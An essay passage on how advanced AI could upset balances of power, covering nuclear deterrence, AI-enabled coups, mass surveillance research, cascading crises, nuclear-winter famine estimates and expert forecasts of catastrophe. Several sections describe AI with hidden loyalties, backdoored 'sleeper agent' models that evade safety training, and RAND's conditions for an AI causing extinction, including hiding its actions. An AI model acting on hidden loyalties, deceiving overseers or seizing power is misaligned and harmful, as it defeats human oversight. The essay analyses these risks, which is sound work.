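However, the comparison with nuclear programmes may be too reassuring. A new nuclear state can deter its enemies but can't usually dominate them. If leaders believed that AI would let a rival do both, they would expect a larger shift in power and might accept more risk to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

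Iraq also shows how a state can act against a danger that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded the country, partly because they believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The invaders made this mistake even though they had satellites and years of inspection reports, and were looking for physical things such as factories and uranium. A government judging a rival's AI would have to look for an ability that even the AI's developers might not know it had.

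## Control of soldiers, officials and citizens

A government's own people can also stop it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can refuse to sign a payment, and workers can stay at home. Even a dictator therefore needs many people to cooperate. AI that did their work could remove this restraint, which is one route to the robust totalitarianism that Dafoe fears.

### A coup that officials and workers stopped

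On 13 March 1920, a German brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, declared himself chancellor, and most of the elected government fled. Kapp had soldiers, but many senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money without an authorised signature. Millions of workers went on strike, stopping much of Berlin's transport, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days.

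If the bank had been automated, its software might also have blocked payments to Kapp, since payment software requires authorisation too. But whoever controls the software can change whose authorisation counts for every payment at once, whereas Kapp would have had to win over the officials one by one. A call to strike would also have had no effect on automated power stations.

Refusal to obey doesn't always protect an elected government. Army leaders had refused to send troops against the brigade, so ministers had to flee. An automated army might have ended the coup in a day if the government had controlled it, but might have kept Kapp in power if he had controlled it.

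### Whose work AI could replace

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, explains that security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it, or let somebody else do so, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Rulers have long tried to weaken this restraint by using foreign mercenaries or troops from distant provinces, who have less sympathy with the local population. The paper says that automated forces could weaken it much further, and that AI might let a state predict unrest and stop it before protesters could exert any pressure.

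A ruler depends on several groups, and AI could replace some of them much more easily than others.

| People a ruler needs | What they can refuse to do | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Sign, pay or pass on orders | AI office workers |
| Soldiers and police | Shoot or make arrests | Armed drones and robots, with AI to direct them |
| Workers | Run power stations, railways and factories | AI and capable robots |
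| Taxpayers | Pay | Income from businesses that AI runs |

AI would probably replace office workers first, because their work needs only computers. General-purpose robots were still clumsy in 2025, so for the first few years of human-level AI a ruler might need far fewer analysts, censors and tax inspectors but would still need people to repair power lines and search houses.

Taxpayers could lose influence even if nobody intended it. Governments that live on oil revenue often depend less on their citizens, and AI could have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that very fast AI-driven growth could leave an even smaller share of people, companies or countries holding most of the wealth. A government that got most of its revenue from three AI companies would have to keep those companies happy, but a tax strike by ordinary citizens would do it little harm.

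### Coups with fewer people

As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to use it to take control of the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea in much more detail in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought. They describe three dangers: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

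AI that is openly loyal to a leader might replace staff who would otherwise put the law first. For example, a president could order that military AI obey the president personally. Other people would at least have a chance to object before the army started using the AI.

A hidden loyalty would be harder to stop. An AI might appear to serve the army while secretly serving the head of the company that trained it, or a foreign spy who had tampered with the training. If the AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

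Experiments suggest that a model can be trained to have hidden behaviour that is hard to detect or remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. An army that buys a finished model and only tests its answers would be in the fourth team's position.

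Exclusive access means that a few people keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Companies already use their best models internally before anyone else can, but this lead currently lasts only months in most cases, and rivals have strong models of their own. Exclusive access would be more dangerous if progress became so fast that a few months' lead was decisive.

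The paper mostly considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which discusses how companies use AI internally, makes a similar assumption about the systems behind such a coup. For human-level AI, the argument about loyalty seems stronger than the one about exclusive access. A soldier who always obeys doesn't need exceptional intelligence, but a plotter whose AI is no better than everyone else's would have to rely on having more copies of it.

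A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. If a coup needs 50 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, it has about an 8 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95⁵⁰). If AI reduced the number to five, the chance would rise to about 77 per cent.

However, the plot would then depend on the AI. If there was a 50 per cent chance that the AI would refuse to help or would report the plot, the chance of keeping it secret would fall to about 39 per cent. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't improve that chance, because copies of one model tend to respond alike. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that plotters who act through other people usually leave a paper trail. AI systems normally keep records of their instructions too, but someone in charge of the system might be able to delete those records.

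### Watching a whole population

Surveillance also used to require many helpers. In 1989 East Germany, a country of 16 million people, had about 91,000 secret police employees and well over 150,000 informers, and they still couldn't read or listen to everything.

AI could do much of the reading needed to monitor citizens' messages. If each person in a country of 80 million wrote 1,000 words of messages a day, reading them all would take about 670,000 people working eight hours a day at 250 words a minute. At $0.04 per million tokens, the price of a fairly basic model in 2025, AI could read them for about $1.6 million a year. This excludes the cost of collecting the messages, and encryption would prevent many of them from being read.

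Reading everything would also produce many false suspicions. If one person in 10,000 was organising protests in a country of 80 million, and the AI identified 99 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag about 8,000 organisers and 800,000 other people. A government that has to prove its cases in court couldn't do much with such a list, but one with enough police could use it if it was willing to harass everyone on it.

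*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local authorities' purchases of facial-recognition AI. When a place had more unrest, its police and other security agencies bought more of this technology the next quarter.

Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder. Agencies buy more AI where people protest more, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. The researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. If AI suppresses protest, weather that favours protest should have less effect where agencies have already bought a lot of AI.

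An increase in past purchases of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. If good protest weather would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents, it would have led to about six. High-resolution cameras alone didn't suppress unrest, but when agencies had bought them as well, a similar increase in the combined measure reduced the weather's effect by at least half.

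Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, so places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by examining AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. The main result is statistically fragile, however. In the simplest analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent, although its significance improves after allowing for differences in population. The data on incidents also come from news reports, and police who can prevent protests may be able to suppress reports of them. The researchers think censorship is unlikely to explain the result, because they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats.

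The researchers don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, also quotes their admission that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. Human-level AI would have much broader abilities than recognising faces, so we can't use the size of the effect to predict what more capable systems would do.

In the same study, police departments hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Facial recognition seems to have replaced some patrol officers while still requiring others to interpret its results. Human-level AI could take over many of those desk jobs too.

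The technology can also spread to other governments. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. The *China Emerging Technologies Report* (2025) from NED, an American foundation that promotes democracy abroad, describes Chinese "city brains" that combine several kinds of data, and warns that China could export its methods of control. The report is better evidence of what China is trying to build than of how well the systems suppress dissent.

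Even a government that knows about a protest needs people willing to use force to stop it. East Germany's secret police had informers throughout the opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the police and troops waiting nearby didn't attack them. The country's leader lost his position nine days later.

### Whom a ruler would still need

Machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs. A ruler who replaced half a million soldiers with drones might depend on a few thousand technicians and factory workers instead. He could pay so few people very well and watch them closely, but each would have more power to disrupt his army than an ordinary soldier has now. Most countries would also have to import advanced chips, which a foreign supplier could refuse to sell.

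Rulers also have rivals within their own regimes. Many dictators divide their armed forces among several commanders so that no general can overthrow them. Putting a single AI in command would undo this precaution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could plant instructions in a military AI, or that an enemy could hack it. A successful hacker could take control of the army, not just disable it. A ruler could buy separate systems from separate suppliers, but he would then have to keep their controllers from working against him.

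In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that someone who seized power without human helpers would have to trust the AI and would have few people to help control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it might keep the power for itself.

Courts, auditors and citizens can also use AI. Beraja and colleagues searched almost three million Chinese government contracts and used a neural network to sort companies' software by purpose. A newspaper or an opposition party could use newer AI to look for suspicious purchases by its own government, as long as the government kept publishing its contracts. But a court that rules an order illegal needs someone to enforce the ruling, and better legal research won't help with that if the police are machines that obey only the president.

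### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for coups, and to train AI systems to follow those rules no matter who gives the orders. They also recommend independent audits for hidden loyalties, strong security against tampering, and shared access to the most powerful systems. They say armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company controls too much of it.

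Existing measures are mostly voluntary or narrow in scope. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026 to describe how the company's models should behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. It gives much the same reason as this argument, that seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation. But the constitution doesn't fully cover models Anthropic trains for specialised uses, and the company can change it. The European Union's AI Act has restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions, but it doesn't cover military or national security uses.

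A dispute in the United States has tested whether an AI company can limit what a government does with its technology by refusing certain uses. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the defence department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the department declared it a risk to the military supply chain.

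On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked that designation, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. But a month later, an appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (Burrows, Montalbano and Chiarodo, 2026, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

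Even a final victory for Anthropic would give citizens only limited protection, because Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can look for one with fewer objections. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomes her ruling but argues that Congress should set limits on surveillance instead of leaving them to private negotiations between the military and AI companies. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had supported Anthropic in court.

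## From a disturbed balance to a catastrophe

People adjust to most disturbances in some way. When an attack took down the British benefits department's website, staff handled urgent cases by telephone. Adjustment fails when damage spreads faster than people can respond or destroys what they would have used to respond, and a nuclear war could do both.

### One chain, from missiles to harvests

If AI made a nuclear-armed state doubt that its missiles would survive an attack, at least four things would have to happen before that doubt led to mass death.

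| Link | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Leaders believe they may lose their second-strike capability | Decoys, more submarines at sea, or evidence that the rival's AI doesn't work |
| A serious crisis begins while they believe this | Diplomacy or luck, since most years bring no such crisis |
| One side uses nuclear weapons and the other retaliates | Officers who question an alarm, leaders who wait, a working hotline |
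| Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests and people starve | An early ceasefire, rain that washes out the smoke, food stocks and trade |

If each of the four links has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. These figures and the ones that follow are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on how someone sets out the problem.

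AI would add only part of that 6 per cent. If leaders had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the same belief without AI, the chain would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening anyway, and AI would add about 3 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how many links the chain is divided into. The last link combines at least three events: the war spreads to many cities, their smoke rises high enough to block sunlight for years, and the food system fails. If an analyst listed these separately and gave each a 50 per cent chance, the estimate would fall from 6 to 1.6 per cent, although the actual danger would be the same. A long list of steps can make a danger look remote unless the analyst remembers that narrower steps are usually more likely.

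Adding routes to catastrophe raises the overall probability of one. If three independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³).

Shared causes make both calculations wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the great powers will distrust each other deeply. If they do, each link in the chain has an 80 per cent chance, and if they get on well, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each link still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of the whole chain is 21 per cent instead of 6. A shared cause could also lower the chance that at least one of the three routes ends in catastrophe. If all three occur together or not at all, that chance is only 5 per cent. But society would then face all three at once, which would have a 1 in 8,000 chance if they were independent.

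Some dangers are hard to divide into links. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats a biological weapon attack as a fairly direct path from an AI's abilities to deaths. But in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, minor failures can combine into a disaster nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to work as intended.

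### When harms make each other worse

Bales's "polycrisis" is a set of crises that are worse together than they would be separately. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of dangerous weapons, unemployment and concentrated wealth. He also claims that these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of the parts, and that the total could be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

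Bales begins with a world that no person or AI dominates, which at first excludes the most familiar stories about AI takeover. But he allows that the interacting harms could later produce a very different world, including one where a few people hold nearly all the power.

He expects the harms to interact mainly because some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Suppose a country has ten emergency teams. A wave of cyberattacks needs seven of them and an outbreak of disease needs six. The country can cope with either alone, but if both happen at once it is three teams short.

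Bales describes four ways in which AI could weaken a society like this:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, especially if ambitious people who can't join the elite try to overthrow it.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks, and leave people too tired of disasters to respond well.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and then have less reason to solve everyone else's problems.
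- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

The harms could also worsen one another. Disinformation might damage the economy, for instance, and people who lost their jobs as a result might become easier to mislead. If each round of harm causes another round half as large, the total is twice the original harm. If each new round is 90 per cent as large as the last, the total is ten times the original, and if the rounds don't shrink at all, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. So a society has to make sure that knock-on effects shrink quickly, but it doesn't have to prevent all of them.

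Bales describes three main routes to catastrophe. In one, a few people or states gain extreme and lasting power. In another, competition leads people to hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody can steer society any more. In the third, AI systems seize control, which he thinks would be easier in a society where power is already concentrated and people can't organise resistance. Mass death is not central to his account, and he mentions nuclear war and pandemics only in a footnote, as other disasters that a weakened society might handle badly.

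Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI, which could change the outcome. If AI gave the country in the example four more emergency teams, the country could handle both emergencies with one team to spare. He acknowledges in his notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, and that AI might make governments more capable. His model therefore covers only the case in which the harms outweigh the benefits.

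Covid supports his point about exhaustion, because it overloaded hospitals and governments in many countries at once. But most of those institutions recovered within a few years, and the knock-on effects shrank.

### How many people a nuclear war could starve

The explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the largest estimates of deaths come from hunger. If cities burned fiercely enough, soot would rise into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out, and the Earth would cool for years. In 2022, Lili Xia and her colleagues used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to study a week-long war between India and Pakistan with about 100 weapons. They estimated that it would kill 27 million people directly, as CBS News reported, and that about 255 million more could starve. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins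 (2025), gives the study's highest totals as more than 2 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between Russia and the United States.

Several assumptions raise the last figure. The scenario involves about 4,400 warheads, while the two countries now deploy about 3,600. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, proposes that future studies model wars of up to 2,000 warheads, and says countries would probably use only about half their weapons. Xia and her colleagues also assumed that international food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt very little.

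Scientists disagree most about the soot. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would send much less of it into the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so widely that a nuclear winter could be anything from impossible to guaranteed.

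Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly don't. Ross, a historian, thinks the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture has influenced their judgement. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Jehn makes a more useful criticism, that outsiders can't reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are not easily available. He also notes that many of the studies that predict famine rely on the same few climate simulations, so they confirm each other less than their number suggests.

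The National Academies concluded that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and how people would behave afterwards. They didn't settle the argument or estimate a death toll. In 2027, a United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war.

How much burns depends on the targets as well as the number of weapons. A disarming strike on desert silos would burn very little, but retaliation against cities could burn a great deal. If the first strike burned many cities, the attacker might starve even if nobody retaliated. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that this risk should discourage a first strike, an idea that Ross says researchers now call "self-assured destruction". The risk can only discourage leaders who believe the pessimistic studies.

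Even a very dark sky might not cause mass starvation. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, as in Xia's worst case. Jehn, who worked on both this study and the 2026 summary, says it suggests that trade, food aid and rapid adaptation could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. To adapt, farmers could move hardier crops to warmer places, and people could grow seaweed or make protein in industrial tanks.

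This would require governments to cooperate just after a nuclear war. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that food trade copes well with minor disruptions but not with major ones. In their model, many countries lost 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports when sunlight was severely reduced. The world's food stores would last roughly nine months. During the much milder rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, several governments restricted exports to protect their own people, which made the shortage worse for everyone else. The last link in the nuclear chain may therefore depend on the ability to cooperate that Bales thinks AI could damage.

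Other effects are much smaller. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, because more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.

### What it would take to kill everyone

A nuclear war could kill most people without causing extinction. If it killed five billion people, about three billion would still be alive. *No Place to Hide?* notes that many remote islands are unlikely targets and that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better than the Northern.

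Engineered diseases are harder to judge. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, which would be about 80 to 400 million people today. That is far above Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths but below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. A worse disease could also stop food, water and electricity supplies if too many workers fell ill or stayed at home. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one paper that describes the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen as "extremely low" and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 for the coming century. Critics think Ord's figure is too high.

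In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. They didn't ask whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. Vermeer described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of them. There are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The team found disease more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the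 AI would also have to find the communities that isolated themselves. The third possibility was that an AI could, if no one stopped it, make a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which is less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary weapons or factories;
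- enough influence over people to make them help and keep its actions hidden;
- the ability to keep going after society had collapsed.

He says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is a strong reason to doubt that an arms race or a mishandled crisis would end in extinction, since nobody involved would be trying to kill everyone.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control of the world would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or give them a false reason to make weapons, and try again if a plan failed. This is a fair criticism if AI has already taken over, but it does little to show that human-level AI could cause extinction by disturbing a balance between people, because the takeover would have to come first.

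### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the chance of several disasters by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. For each disaster, the experts' figures in the table are from specialists in that subject.

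| Disaster by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts gave higher figures in every row: twice as high for a nuclear catastrophe and a hundred times as high for extinction by an engineered pathogen. The two groups hardly moved closer together over months of exchanging arguments. In a later study, published in 2024, the institute asked how likely it was that a nuclear disaster would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent.

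Both groups have weaknesses. People who already worry about a danger are more likely to become experts in it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting events in 2100. Both groups have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent, but two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. However, forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will improve may still be right about how well people will cope with it.

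Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe one with 2,778 respondents, published in 2024, in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, mostly because he gave AI that escapes human control a one in ten chance of causing one. He said he meant his figures only to show the right order of magnitude.

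None of these forecasts isolates the danger from human-level AI. The AI forecasts also cover superintelligence, which probably accounts for much of the concern about extinction, and the nuclear forecasts include wars unrelated to AI. RAND researchers have described six ways AI could cause a war, but they think it probably won't.

### Earlier alarms

People have often overestimated how badly societies would cope with a new weapon. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". A few years later, British planners feared that two months of German bombing could kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War, and society didn't collapse. The government had also given out tens of millions of gas masks, but neither Britain nor Germany dropped gas on the other's cities, partly because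 each feared retaliation.

Baldwin was less wrong about other places and later years. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, and five months later one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city. Anyone who concluded in 1941 that the fear of bombers was exaggerated would have been right for only a few years.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though many more could have built them. His forecast may have failed partly because governments took it seriously. The fear he expressed helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and American promises of protection gave some allies less reason to want their own bombs.

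Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned in 2012 of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that could cause physical destruction and loss of life. Cyberattacks have since done billions of dollars of damage, but none has caused nearly as many deaths as the attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed about 2,400 Americans.

These famous warnings didn't come true, or not when people expected, so they make people look more adaptable than they are. Scientists also warned for years that the world was badly prepared for a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid caused nearly 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. That is a catastrophe by Sotala's definition. People adapted quickly by historical standards, so even adaptation that prevents collapse can come too late to save millions of people.

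### Counting near misses

A more basic objection to taking comfort from the past is that only survivors can look back at it. If an earlier disaster had killed everybody, nobody would be here to write about exaggerated fears, so people will always find that humanity has survived so far, however lucky it was.

This objection is strong for extinction but much weaker for nuclear war, because even the most pessimistic famine estimates leave billions of survivors who would know about the war. The absence of such a war is therefore real evidence about the risk, though it doesn't show that the risk is low. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 2 per cent (0.95⁷⁷). At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 46 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent a year is therefore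 compatible with there having been no nuclear war since 1949, but if that risk continued, a nuclear war by 2100 would be slightly more likely than not.

Near misses provide more information. Besides the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the best-known case happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before they realised the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

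If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 40 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been about 10 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because it is hard to tell how many other safeguards would have worked if the last one tested had failed. But in 1962 and 1983, the last safeguard tested seems to have been an officer who doubted what was happening and had enough time to say so. If AI takes over that job, or leaves officers less time to do it, the years since 1949 will be a poorer guide to the risk.
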